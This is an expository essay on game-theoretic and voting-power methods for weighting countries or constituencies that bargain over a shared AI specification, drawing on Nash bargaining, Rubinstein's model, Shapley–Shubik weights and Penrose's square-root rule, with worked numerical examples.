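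In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). Support differed moderately between countries. The strongest predictor of support was how beneficial a respondent thought AI was in general. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries.

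People can be grouped by their values instead of by country, but this leaves most of the disagreement inside the groups. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries who said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted these people into eleven profiles based on their other values. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the profiles. Differences this small can account for at most about 2% of the variation in individuals' views of AI.

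Differences between national averages can nevertheless be large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a global average of 54% on one measure of attitudes to AI, compared with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes the divide in a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries as geographical, not ideological. Even with such gaps, people within each country can disagree widely. If two equally large countries averaged 81% and 54%, the difference between them would account for only about 8% of the variation among their inhabitants.

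Some of the variation within countries is surely noise, since people answer survey questions carelessly or differently from day to day. But some of it follows a pattern found across countries. According to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?*, in every country that the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to report concern about AI.

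If most disagreement lies within countries, what the representatives report can matter more than their weights. If 51% of people in A, 45% in B and 60% in C prefer the strict specification to the loose one, geometric-mean reports give the strict one a probability of 50.1% under population weights and 52% under equal weights. If each representative instead reports only the preference of their country's majority, the probabilities are 80.6% and 66.7%. Changing the weights moves the probability by about 2 percentage points with geometric-mean reports and 14 with majority reports, while changing the type of report moves it by about 15 points under equal weights and 30 under population weights.

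## Weights as bargaining power

One party can have more weight than another even if nobody decided that it deserves more. When parties exchange offers, the one that loses less by waiting, or that proposes more often, tends to get a better deal, and in several standard models the outcome is exactly a weighted Nash solution. This research follows Nash's proposal to test a bargaining rule by writing down the moves open to the parties and checking whether self-interested parties would reach the outcome the rule selects. The weights in such models measure bargaining power, and they depend on the procedure and on the parties' circumstances.

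### Patience

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two parties who divide 1 unit by taking turns to make offers. They can continue for any number of rounds, but each refusal causes a delay, and both would rather have their share now than later. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show that if neither party believes threats that the other would have no reason to carry out, they agree at once on the only possible division.

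Suppose that a delay of one round multiplies the value of a share by δ₁ for party 1 and by δ₂ for party 2, where both numbers are a little below 1. Let x be what party 1 keeps when it proposes, and y what party 2 keeps when it proposes. If party 2 refuses an offer, it can get y one round later, which is worth δ₂y today. Party 1 therefore offers exactly δ₂y, and by the same reasoning party 2 offers δ₁x:

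1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

Solving the two equations gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Now let the rounds become very short. If party 1 discounts the future at a rate of r₁ a year and a round lasts τ years, δ₁ is approximately 1 − r₁τ, and δ₂ is approximately 1 − r₂τ. The top of the fraction is then about r₂τ and the bottom about (r₁ + r₂)τ, so party 1's share approaches

r₂/(r₁ + r₂)

A party's share thus grows with the other party's impatience. If party 1 discounts at 5% a year and party 2 at 15%, party 1 gets 3/4. With only one offer a year, party 1 would get 0.768 if it made the first offer and 0.731 if it made the second. With monthly offers, it would get 0.752 or 0.748, so going first would give it almost no advantage.

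This share is also a weight. When the parties bargain over something other than a fixed sum, party 1's proposal gives the two of them utilities of u₁ and δ₂v₂, and party 2's proposal gives them δ₁u₁ and v₂. If party 1's utility is raised to the power 1/r₁ and party 2's to the power 1/r₂, a delay of one round reduces both by the same proportion, because each exponent offsets that party's impatience. The two proposals therefore give the same product of these powers. As the rounds get shorter, the proposals move towards each other along the edge of the feasible set, and two points with equal products can only meet where the product is largest. Scaled to sum to one, the exponents are r₂/(r₁ + r₂) for party 1 and r₁/(r₁ + r₂) for party 2.

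Binmore and colleagues warn against reading too much into these weights. Someone's choices between shares at different dates do not determine a unique utility function. If party 2 values a share b at b and discounts at 15%, it would make the same choices if it valued b at its cube root and discounted at 5%. Both parties then have the same discount rate and equal weights, but the rule still gives party 1 its 3/4, because the cube root has the same effect as party 2's smaller weight. A weight based on patience therefore means little until the parties have fixed their scales of utility. The scales that Nash used come from attitudes to risk, and nothing ensures that they suit choices about time.

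The form of the delay cost also affects the division. Suppose each round of delay costs a party a fixed amount and party 1 makes the first offer. Party 1 then gets the whole unit if its cost is even slightly lower than party 2's, but only an amount equal to party 2's cost per round if its own cost is higher.

The result can also fail when the parties have few options. If they can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and each values a payoff in the next round at more than 99% of the same payoff now, any division can be an equilibrium. Similarly, patience may not determine which specification negotiators adopt if they choose from a short list and refuse lotteries.

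Parties may settle to avoid delay, but also because an election or a scandal might end the talks for good. Suppose such events occur at a rate of λ a year and would leave both parties with nothing. The weights are then proportional to 1/(λ + r₁) and 1/(λ + r₂). With discount rates of 5% and 15%, party 1's weight falls from 0.75 when λ is zero to 0.625 when it is 0.1, and to 0.52 when it is 1. As the risk of collapse rises, the outcome approaches that of Nash's original rule, which weights the parties equally, because a collapse hurts both parties however patient they are.

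### The chance to propose

When three parties bargain by alternating offers, the model predicts almost nothing about how they will divide what is at stake. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by the economist Avner Shaked in which three players take turns to propose a division. If a delay of one round reduces the value of a share by no more than half, every possible division can be an equilibrium, because each player expects the others to punish anyone who asks for more.

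Economists usually avoid this by considering only stationary strategies, in which a party makes the same offer whenever it proposes and ignores earlier rounds when judging an offer. This is a strong assumption because, as Binmore and colleagues point out, it requires a party to keep expecting an even split from an opponent who has demanded 60% every time.

Under that assumption, weights can come from the right to propose, as shares did in Hart and Mas-Colell's random-proposer model. *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution* (Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski, 2010) generalises this to any number of parties, feasible sets with a smooth boundary, and procedures in which the next proposer depends on the last one. As the risk that a refusal ends the talks approaches zero, all the proposals approach the weighted Nash solution, and each party's weight is the share of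 rounds in which it would propose if the talks went on forever.

For example, suppose that after A proposes, A proposes again with probability 1/2, and B and C propose next with probability 1/4 each. After B or C proposes, all three are equally likely to propose next. In the long run A makes 40% of the proposals and B and C make 30% each, so their weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Who proposes first has no effect in the limit, so if the three take turns, they have equal weights even if A always opens the talks.

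A proposer's advantage in any single round shrinks as the risk that negotiations will collapse falls, but what the other parties will accept still depends on their chances of proposing later. In models where one party makes all the offers, that party has all the bargaining power.

Britz and colleagues cite work showing that the result can fail for three or more parties if the edge of the feasible set is not smooth. In the three-constituency example, the compromise specification is a sharp corner of that set, but working through the offers directly still gives the expected answer. When the parties have equal chances to propose, they approach the compromise. If A proposes 77.5% of the time, its utility approaches 0.775, the same as under the weighted Nash solution.

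In a real negotiation, seemingly minor rules, such as who drafts the text after a failed round, can therefore have the same effect as a formal weight. If delegations insist on equal weights but let one government do the drafting, their bargaining power is probably still unequal.

### Consensus in the shadow of a vote

Many committees look for an agreement that everyone can accept, even though their rules would let a smaller group impose one. In *Noncooperative Foundations of Bargaining Power in Committees*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) study how the voting rule affects the agreement in such cases. In their model, a committee can enforce an agreement if a winning coalition supports it and nobody ends up worse off than without an agreement.

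They summarise their earlier theorem, which adds the voting rule to Nash's framework. Four of its conditions adapt Nash's: efficiency, independence of irrelevant alternatives, invariance to the scale of utilities, and a form of symmetry that allows members to differ in their votes as well as their preferences. Under the fifth, a member whose vote never makes a difference gets only their disagreement payoff. Any solution that satisfies all five conditions is a weighted Nash solution whose weights depend only on the voting rule.

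Singling out one set of weights requires a further condition, called transfer, which applies to the division of a fixed sum. Suppose a coalition wins under two voting rules, but would lose under either if any member left. If both rules are changed so that this coalition no longer wins, each member's payoff must change by the same amount under both rules. The only weights that satisfy all six conditions are those of the Shapley–Shubik index, which applies the Shapley value to votes.

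Members again arrive in random order, and the one whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal. A member's index is the fraction of all orders in which that member is pivotal.

Suppose A, B and C can adopt a specification if at least two of them support it and those supporters represent a majority of the combined population of 129 million. A can then win with either partner, but B and C cannot win without A. The six possible orders are:

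| Order of joining | Pivotal constituency |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A is pivotal in four orders out of six, and B and C in one each, so the weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. B has no more weight than C despite having over six times its population, because A needs only one partner and can choose either. If the three were dividing 129 million dollars, A would get 86 million and the others 21.5 million each. In the specification example, the three would still adopt the compromise, since A's weight stays below 0.7.

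Other voting rules give different weights. Under unanimity, the last constituency to join is always pivotal, so each has a weight of 1/3, as in Nash's original rule. A rule that required only a majority of the population would make A pivotal in every order and leave B and C with no weight.

In Laruelle and Valenciano's model, the voting rule matters even though everyone has to accept the agreement, because a member needs the support of a winning coalition to make a proposal. In the simplest version, members join a coalition in random order until it can win, and the last to join proposes to the whole committee. Each member's chance of proposing equals their Shapley–Shubik index, and the weights follow from these chances as they did from the random choice of proposers.

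Slightly different procedures produce different weights, however. Suppose each member's chance of becoming the proposer depends on how many winning coalitions need their support. A is needed in three coalitions and B and C in one each, so the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. These are the values of the normalised Banzhaf index, another well-known measure of voting power. Laruelle and Valenciano regard the Shapley–Shubik index as a natural reference point because its procedure is so simple. But they say it would be naive to call their results predictions, since the results assume that members are rational, know everyone's preferences and keep to the procedure.

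### Ratification at home

A government that signs an agreement may still need approval from its own legislature. *Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024) models two groups that divide a fixed surplus and must each ratify the deal by a vote. A group's size does not affect the total it receives. That total rises if more of the group's members must vote in favour, and falls if the group delegates the talks to a few members.

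In the Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, Ravideep Sethi explains the effect using the example of a treaty between the United States and Canada. If a simple majority could ratify it, Canada could propose a deal that benefits only 26 of the 50 states. Under a two-thirds rule, Canada would need the support of 34, so it would have less scope to play the states off against each other. Delegation to a committee has the opposite effect, because members outside the committee know they cannot shape a deal in their own favour and so settle for less.

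Sethi and Yoo illustrate both effects with the 1944 treaty on the rivers shared by the United States and Mexico. The United States received more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and in return let Mexico have more from the Colorado, whose main users were farmers in California. The chairman of the Senate committee that handled much of the negotiation came from Texas, but the treaty also needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could exploit the division. The case shows how the mechanism could operate, though nobody knows what the United States would have obtained under different rules.

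The finding about size is less settled than the one about ratification. Sethi and Yoo (2020) concluded from an earlier version of the model, in which smaller groups got more, that dictatorships have an inherent advantage over democracies in bargaining. In the 2024 version, size has no effect. Neither version gives a larger population more power simply because it is larger, so anyone who wants weights to rise with population would need to argue for it on other grounds.

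Earlier theorists disagreed about whether ratification helps a negotiator. The political scientist Macartan Humphreys argues that some models showed no effect because they left out strategic behavior by those who ratify. With that behavior included, a ratification requirement consistently helps the negotiator in the same settings. The negotiator gains from unity at home on issues where the two sides agree, and from division at home where they disagree.

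How far this applies to an AI specification depends on whether its terms can favour some members of a constituency over others. If a specification is worth the same to everyone in A, they all vote the same way and the threshold makes no difference. If it benefits A's hospitals but hurts its biotechnology firms, the other parties can seek the majority that requires the smallest concessions, and a higher threshold makes them concede more. A higher threshold may also block an agreement that most people in A want, a risk that models of dividing a fixed surplus omit.

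Rules that tie formal weights to bargaining power can also be manipulated, because a constituency could increase its weight by amending its own ratification law.

### A weight and a fallback

Power can also come from a good fallback, which enters the calculation as a disagreement payoff. A good fallback is easy to confuse with a larger weight because both give a party more. In the three-constituency example, suppose everyone has equal weight and C gains an alternative that raises its disagreement payoff above zero. The parties keep the compromise, with 0.7 for each, until C's disagreement payoff passes 0.55. Above that, they choose a lottery between the compromise and C's ideal.

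If C's disagreement payoff is d and the lottery selects C's ideal with probability p, C gains 0.7 + 0.3p − d, and A and B each gain 0.7(1 − p). The product of the three gains is largest when p = (2d − 1.1)/0.9, which is zero at d = 0.55 and 1/9 at d = 0.6. The table compares this case with one in which C has a weight of 0.75 instead and one in which C has both advantages.

| C's weight | C's disagreement payoff | C's utility | Utility of A and of B |
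|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.733 | 0.622 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.900 | 0.233 |

C's higher disagreement payoff alone lowers A's and B's payoffs by 0.078 each, and C's larger weight alone lowers them by 0.117 each. Together they lower each payoff by 0.467, well over twice the sum of the separate effects. With a disagreement payoff of 0.6, C gains only 0.1 from the compromise, so a small improvement is a large percentage of its gain, and the weight of 0.75 multiplies that percentage.

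An arbitrator could mistakenly count one advantage twice. If C can build a good AI system of its own, C's disagreement payoff already reflects this. Giving C a larger weight for the same reason would cut the utility of A and B from 0.622 to 0.233. A larger weight needs a separate basis, such as patience or control of the agenda. Wealth is especially hard to assign to either the disagreement payoff or the weight, because a rich country may have both a better fallback and more time.

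Binmore and colleagues distinguish three fallbacks that might count as the disagreement payoff: what a party gets if an outside event ends the talks, what it gets while the talks continue, and what it could get by walking out. The first matters most when the parties mainly fear a collapse, and the second when they mainly fear delay. In a wage dispute, for example, the second is the income the firm and the workers have during a strike.

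A party's option to walk out works differently from both. If it is worth less than the party would otherwise get from the agreement, it changes nothing, because the threat to take it is not credible. If it is worth more, the party gets exactly the value of the option, and the other side gets what remains.

By the same principle, if C could walk out and get 0.6, the option would have no effect, because C already gets 0.7 from the compromise. An option worth 0.8 would raise C's utility to 0.8 and leave A and B with 0.467 each. If the 0.8 were a disagreement payoff instead, C would get 0.867 and A and B 0.311 each. The parties should therefore establish whether C would receive the value of its alternative during a deadlock or only after leaving for good.

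### Unequal weights in climate agreements

*Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements* (Yu, van Ierland and colleagues, 2017) shows what different weights could do in practice by simulating agreements among 12 regions over a hundred years. Each region first decides whether to join a single agreement. The members then cut emissions by the amounts that maximise their combined payoff, and use payments to divide the gains according to a weighted Nash solution. Each region's disagreement payoff is what it gets if nobody cooperates.

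An agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Leaving is tempting because a region outside the agreement still benefits from the others' cuts. Yu and colleagues tested every possible coalition with equal weights and with five sets of unequal weights. The last column below is calculated from their figures. It shows the increase in the world's total payoff under the best stable agreement, as a share of the increase that all 12 regions could achieve together.

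| Basis of the weights | Stable agreements | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3, with three members each | 9% |
| Discount factor (patience) | 2, with three members each | 8% |
| Size of emission cuts | 6, with two members each | 8% |
| Cost of emission cuts | 6, with two members each | 8% |
| Low benefit from the cuts | 5, with two members each | 2% |
| GDP | 1 with four members, 1 with two | 23% |

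Weights based on GDP did best because they brought the United States and China into the same agreement, along with Brazil and the richer Asian economies. Every region except the United States had a higher payoff than under the best agreement with equal weights, even Brazil, whose weight was only 0.07. Despite its weight of 0.67, the United States earned about 4.1 trillion dollars over the century as a member, compared with 4.4 trillion as an outsider to the best equal-weight agreement.

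Weights also changed who would pay whom. In an agreement among all 12 regions, the United States would pay 6.4 trillion dollars with weights based on patience and 1.3 trillion with weights based on GDP. Brazil would receive 7.6 trillion if low-benefit regions had more weight, but 1.7 trillion under GDP weights. However, none of the six sets of weights made this agreement stable.

Not all of these weights measure bargaining power. Yu and colleagues justify the two weights based on emission cuts and their costs by saying that a region that contributes more can claim more, which is an argument about what regions deserve. The weights based on low benefits rest on the assumption that a region with little to lose from climate change can bargain harder. That may be true, but the regions' payoffs already include those benefits, so the weights may count the same advantage twice.

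Yu and colleagues' test of patience was weak because it made weights proportional to discount factors, which hardly differ between regions. In a coalition of Russia, China and Brazil, this gives China a weight of 0.32, close to an equal share, although its discount rate in the model is 11% and the other two countries' rates are about 4%. Rubinstein's model suggests weights inversely proportional to discount rates, and extending that formula to three parties would give China only 0.16. The study therefore does not show that patience has little effect.

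The largest improvement came when Yu and colleagues first gave each member what it could get by leaving the agreement, and divided only the remainder by weight. This produced more than 190 stable agreements, some with six members, and the best one achieved 36% of the possible gain. Under this rule, the weights no longer affected which agreements were stable.

### Whether power weights make an agreement last

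Yu and colleagues conclude that a climate agreement should attract large emitters, and that letting economically powerful regions gain more would give them a reason to join. They admit this may be controversial. The same reasoning could apply to a specification. If the formal weights gave a strong party much less than it could get in an open negotiation, it might refuse to join, or sign and then demand new terms.

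Their own results support a more limited conclusion. Once every member receives at least what it could get by leaving, no member has a reason to leave, whatever the weights are. Climate policy also makes staying out unusually attractive, because outsiders benefit without contributing. No one can benefit this way from a specification that takes effect only if everyone accepts it, and the weighted Nash solution already leaves each party better off than its fallback.

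Reopening an agreement is a more serious threat than leaving it. Suppose A's patience and control of the agenda would give it a weight of 0.775 in an open negotiation, but the parties have adopted equal weights and the compromise. A gets 0.7 instead of 0.775. It would get nothing if it left, so the others need not believe a threat to leave. But if A could easily restart the talks at any time, with the specification still in force, it would have good reason to keep trying. Power weights are therefore most useful where agreements are easy to reopen, though a fixed term or a demanding amendment procedure could also prevent much of this renegotiation.

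Power weights can also go out of date. A change of government can make a country less patient, and a new chair can change who makes proposals. An agreement's weights would need constant revision to keep reflecting bargaining power.

More fundamentally, none of these derivations gives a reason why the strong should get more. Binmore and colleagues say that their theory has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbitrator would settle a dispute. For example, a constituency that urgently needs an AI system for its hospitals might discount delay at 15% a year, while one that already has good hospitals discounts it at 5%. If these were the only two parties, the first would have a weight of 0.25 because it is less patient. An arbitrator who adopted that weight would be penalising its people for needing the system sooner.

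Weights that come from the procedure have even less authority, because somebody chose the procedure. If A has a larger weight because it has the right to draft most of the proposals, that weight cannot justify giving A the right. Laruelle and Valenciano think their weights can help a committee assess a voting rule before adopting it, but the committee still has to decide how it wants power to be distributed.

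Power still limits which weights the parties will accept, because they first have to agree on the rule. A party that expects 0.775 from an open negotiation has some reason to reject a rule that would give it 0.7, but the risk of failure could outweigh the difference. If A thinks an open negotiation has a 10% chance of ending with no agreement, its expected utility from negotiating is just under 0.7, so it does slightly better by accepting equal weights.

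## Weights by population

Patience or control of the agenda can explain why one party gets more than another, but neither shows that it should. People who want the weights to be fair usually start from population. The rule "weight proportional to population to the power α" covers the three candidates with serious defenders: equal weights (α = 0), square-root weights (α = 1/2) and proportional weights (α = 1). In the three-constituency example, they lead to these agreements:

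| Rule | Weights of A, B and C | A's gain | Gain of B and of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Square-root | 0.588, 0.294, 0.118 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Proportional | 0.775, 0.194, 0.031 | 0.775 | 0.525 |

Each constituency can gain at most 1, so the rule guarantees it a gain of at least its weight. C's guaranteed gain therefore falls from 0.333 to 0.118 and then to 0.031, although its actual gain changes much less.

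The agreement starts to move towards A's ideal at an exponent of about 0.77, where A's weight passes 0.7. This threshold depends on how good the compromise is. If the compromise were worth only 0.5 to each constituency, the shift would begin at an exponent of about 0.32, and square-root weights would give A 0.588 and the others 0.412. Choosing square-root weights over equal ones can therefore change the agreement when the parties lack a good compromise, even if it would make no difference when they have one.

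### Equal weights and small peoples

The Charter of the United Nations rests on the sovereign equality of its members, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, mention other bodies in which votes rise only weakly with population or not at all, including the Assembly of the African Union and the Governing Council of the European Central Bank.

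One argument for equal weights is that each party gives up the same right. A government that accepts a joint specification loses the right to set its own rules for the AI system. C gives up this right as completely as A does, and a state's legal authority over its territory doesn't grow with its population. If the parties are pooling equal rights, it seems natural to give them equal weights in return.

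The protection of small peoples is probably a stronger argument. C's four million people have their own language and religion and will be outnumbered on every clause that affects either, so they can't expect to offset losses on some clauses with wins on others. Proportional weights guarantee them 3.1% of their best deal each time, and when the parties divide a fixed sum, they get exactly 3.1%. Equal weights raise both figures to a third. Whatever its weight, C can refuse any agreement that leaves it worse off than no agreement, but this veto gives it little protection if it would do badly without an agreement.

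There is also a practical advantage, since nobody has to count anyone. Under population weights, every government has a reason to inflate its census.

Equal weights protect small peoples only if they have their own government. Suppose four million people in A speak a minority language. They get no seat, while C's four million people get a third of the total weight. This is a problem for the usual defence of giving each person in C so much more weight than each person in A, which is that constituencies deserve equal standing. A rule meant to protect small peoples would also have to do something for those without a state.

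### Proportional weights and the neutral voting rule

The case for proportional weights is that a person's claim on a decision that affects her doesn't depend on how many compatriots she has. Each of the 129 million people contributes the same weight, wherever she lives. When the people within each constituency have the same preferences and fallback, proportional weights produce the agreement that all the people would reach by bargaining in person.

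Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives*, apply this idea to the choice of a "neutral" voting rule for a committee that seeks consensus among representatives of groups of different sizes. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, summarise that neutrality requires each representative's bargaining power to be proportional to the size of the constituency, presuming that the committee decides unanimously. In Laruelle and Valenciano's earlier model, a neutral rule gives the members weights equal to their population shares.

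They base the rule on the Nash solution as a compromise between equality and efficiency. The inequality behind each party's guarantee shows one sense in which it is such a compromise. If population shares are the weights and each person's gain is measured as a multiple of what she gets at the solution, then everyone gains 1 at the solution. By the inequality, no other feasible agreement has an average gain above 1 across the population. In these units, the solution gives everyone an equal gain and also has the largest possible total.

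The units matter a lot because they depend on the solution itself. If the utilities in the three-constituency example are comparable between people, maximising the total gain would select A's ideal, which gives 100 million people a gain of 1 and 29 million people nothing. Maximising the smallest gain would select the compromise specification, which gives everyone 0.7. The population-weighted solution falls between these two.

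A committee may have no neutral voting rule available. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012) point out in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* that voting rules produce very few distributions of power among three members. On the Shapley–Shubik index, A can have 2/3 of the power or all of it, but nothing in between, so no rule gives it 0.775. The problem shrinks as the number of members grows. Parties that calculate the weighted Nash solution directly avoid it, because they can choose any weights.

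They would still have to decide whom to count. Penrose's square-root rule, discussed next, refers to the people on each nation's voting list, while participants in the European debate have almost always used total population. The US Supreme Court discussed another option, counting eligible or registered voters, in *Evenwel v. Abbott*. For an AI specification, total population seems the best choice, since a system that screens DNA orders or runs a power grid affects children and resident foreigners as much as voters.

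Proportional weights equalise people's contributions to the decision, but the results can still be very unequal. A shared specification guarantees every person in A 77.5% of her best outcome and every person in C 3.1%. Someone who thinks each person should have an equal prospect of getting her way will find this unsatisfactory, and more accurate population counts would not remove the inequality.

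### Penrose's square root

In 1946, the statistician Lionel Penrose argued that weighting delegates' votes in an international assembly in proportion to their countries' populations would give the people of large countries too much influence. In a yes-or-no vote, a person affects the result only if her vote decides the outcome in her own country and her country's delegate then decides the outcome in the assembly. Penrose wanted everyone to have the same chance of doing both.

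Suppose a country has n voters, where n is the odd number 2k + 1, and each votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of the others. One voter decides the result exactly when the other 2k split evenly. There are 2^(2k) equally likely ways for them to vote. The number of even splits is the number of ways to choose k people out of 2k, which is (2k)!/(k! × k!). The chance of deciding the vote is therefore

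(2k)!/(k! × k! × 2^(2k)) ≈ √(2/(πn))

where the approximation comes from Stirling's formula for large factorials. With five voters, the exact chance is 6/16, or 0.375, and the approximation gives 0.357. For large electorates the two are practically the same.

The square root appears because independent votes partly cancel out. The number of yes votes typically differs from n/2 by an amount that grows as √n, so the result is spread over roughly √n likely values, including a tie.

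If everyone votes, a person in A has about one chance in 12,500 of deciding A's vote, and a person in C has about one in 2,500 of deciding C's. A has 25 times as many people as C, but each has a fifth of the chance. For people in A and C to have equal influence, A's delegate must be five times as likely as C's to decide the vote in the assembly. If A's delegate were 25 times as likely, each person in A would have five times as much influence as each person in C.

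According to *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011), the same weights also minimise the average number of people on the losing side of the union's decision, provided that every state is large and half of the total weight is enough to pass a proposal. This result is known as Morriss's second square-root law.

Kurz and colleagues write that Poland's president and prime minister invoked Penrose's rule in the negotiations over the Treaty of Lisbon because it suited Polish interests.

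Critics object that Penrose treats votes as coin tosses, and real elections suggest they are right. In the 2015 version of their work, Kurz and colleagues cite a poll-based estimate that a single vote had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. Penrose's formula gives one in 14,000 for a single electorate of 130 million. The Electoral College complicates the comparison, but it can't account for a gap that large.

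The error matters because it changes how influence depends on size. Suppose that on each question, the share of a country's people inclined to vote yes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Then every total of yes votes among the other 2k voters, from 0 to 2k, is equally likely. There are n such totals, so the chance of an even split is exactly 1/n. A person in A now has a twenty-fifth of the chance of a person in C, so equal influence requires A's delegate to have 25 times the chance of C's delegate in the assembly.

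### Independent opinions and shared ones

Barberà and Jackson (2003), in *On the Weights of Nations*, start from a different goal but reach a similar conclusion. They look for the voting weights that maximise the total expected utility of everyone in a union. When a country's delegate votes yes, the assembly doesn't know how many people at home agree. The best weight for that delegate is the expected number of people on her side minus the number against her. If 62% of a country favours a proposal and 38% opposes it, the difference is 24% of the population.

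In their example, two countries have one inhabitant each and a third has three, all with independent opinions. The three people in the large country agree a quarter of the time, which gives a surplus of 3, and otherwise split two to one, which gives a surplus of 1. The average surplus is 1.5, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which let any two countries outvote the third. Proportional weights of 1, 1 and 3 would let the large country decide alone, even when its inhabitants split two to one and both other countries side with the minority. If each person who gets their way counts as 1 and each who doesn't counts as −1, the expected total is 1.75 with the best weights and 1.5 with proportional ones.

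To extend this to real populations, Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks of people who think alike, such as farmers or union members, with each block thinking independently of the others. Suppose every block has a million people, and A has 100 blocks, B 25 and C 4. The opinions of A's many blocks partly cancel out, as those of Penrose's voters do. The expected surpluses are then about 8.0, 4.0 and 1.5 million people, which gives A 5.3 times C's weight, close to the square-root ratio of 5. If every country instead has the same number of blocks, A's blocks and its expected surplus are both 25 times as large as C's, so proportional weights are best.

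Barberà and Jackson compared both versions with the voting weights that the Treaty of Nice set for the European Union in 2000. Weights based on blocks of a million people explained 96% of the variation in the treaty's weights, and proportional weights explained 80%. The closer fit shows which assumption would justify the treaty's weights, but it isn't evidence that Europeans' opinions come in such blocks. Barberà and Jackson suspect that reality is between the two versions, since Malta surely has more than one block but fewer than the largest members.

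Maximising total utility can leave small countries with no influence. If three countries consist of one, one and seven blocks of equal size, the best rule lets the largest country decide everything. The weights also depend on how closely the delegate's vote reflects what the population wants. If a dictator's vote has no connection with what the population wants, Barberà and Jackson would give it a weight of zero, however many people the country has.

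Few clauses of an AI specification are naturally yes-or-no questions. The risk limit in the DNA-screening example could take any value on a scale, and Kurz and colleagues study such decisions. In their model, each person has a favourite point on the scale and likes other points less the further away they are. Each delegate takes the position of the median voter at home. The assembly then adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions, the point where the delegates on each side have less than half of the total weight.

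A voter's chance of being the median in a population of n is 1/n, since all n voters are equally likely to be in the middle. For voters to have equal influence, a delegate's chance of being the weighted median must therefore be proportional to n. At first this seems to require weights proportional to population, even when voters' opinions are independent.

Large countries have an advantage in where their delegates stand. The standard deviation of the median of n independent opinions falls as 1/√n, so A's delegate is usually much closer to the centre than C's. The assembly's decision is usually near the centre too. With many countries and equal weights, A's delegate is therefore already five times as likely as C's to be the weighted median. Multiplying A's weight by five raises this ratio to the required 25, so square-root weights are right in this case too.

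This advantage almost disappears once people in the same country share even a little of their opinion. Suppose each person's position is the sum of an individual component with variance σ² and a national component with variance s², and both follow a bell curve. The variance of a delegate's position is then about

πσ²/(2n) + s²

Only the first term shrinks as the population grows. If the standard deviation of the national component is 1% of that of the individual component, A's advantage over C falls from a factor of 5 to 1.002. Proportional weights are then right, at least with many constituencies, even though nationality explains only about 0.01% of the variation in people's opinions.

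The surveys that found wide disagreement within countries don't favour square-root weights, because proportional weights would be better even if the national component were far smaller than those surveys suggest. In the comparison of two countries where 81% and 54% of people viewed AI favourably, nationality explained about 8% of the variation, hundreds of times more than 0.01%.

Kurz and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they simulated a union with the populations of the 27 EU members. They raised the variance between countries to only about 12 millionths of the variance within them, yet the best rule still changed from one based on square roots to one that makes each country's Shapley–Shubik index proportional to its population.

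They add that someone designing a constitution to last might have moral reasons to ignore national differences, even if these exist. Kurz and colleagues (2016) answer this fairly well. If people in different countries really were interchangeable, nobody could object to redrawing the borders to give all constituencies the same population, and the question of weights would not arise. The reasons for keeping borders where they are, such as a common language and history, are also reasons to expect people within a country to share opinions.

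### From votes to guaranteed gains

Laruelle and Valenciano, in *Voting power*, distinguish between two kinds of committee. A "take-it-or-leave-it" committee can only vote to accept or reject proposals from outside. A bargaining committee can change the proposal as it looks for unanimous agreement. Penrose, and Barberà and Jackson, analyse take-it-or-leave-it votes. Kurz and colleagues study a scale that allows intermediate positions, but a majority can still impose one on everybody else. Representatives who negotiate a specification that all of them must accept form a bargaining committee.

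In a simple majority vote with square-root weights, A has 10 of the 17 votes and always wins. B and C have no influence because their votes can never change the result. The same weights lead to the compromise in the weighted Nash solution, because the Nash product depends on every party's gain.

The square-root argument applies to bargaining only with a further premise about what the representatives report. In the earlier case, the parties could agree only on a strict specification, a loose one or a lottery between them. If each representative reports only what the majority at home wants, the probability of the strict specification is the combined weight of the constituencies whose majorities prefer it. With square-root weights and Penrose's independent voters, a person in A has one chance in 12,500 of shifting that probability by 0.588, and a person in C has one chance in 2,500 of shifting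 it by 0.118. On average, each shifts it by about 0.00005, so they have equal influence.

If the representatives instead report the geometric mean of their members' gains, the probability of the strict specification becomes a weighted average of the share of people in each constituency who prefer it. One person shifts her constituency's share by 1/n, whether or not the others are evenly split. Equal influence therefore requires weights proportional to n, and square-root weights would give a person in C five times the influence of a person in A.

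Barberà and Jackson's argument depends on the same premise. Their weights compensate for the fact that a yes-or-no vote doesn't show how divided a country is. A geometric-mean report already includes this information, so reducing A's weight because its people tend to cancel each other out would discount A for their disagreement twice.

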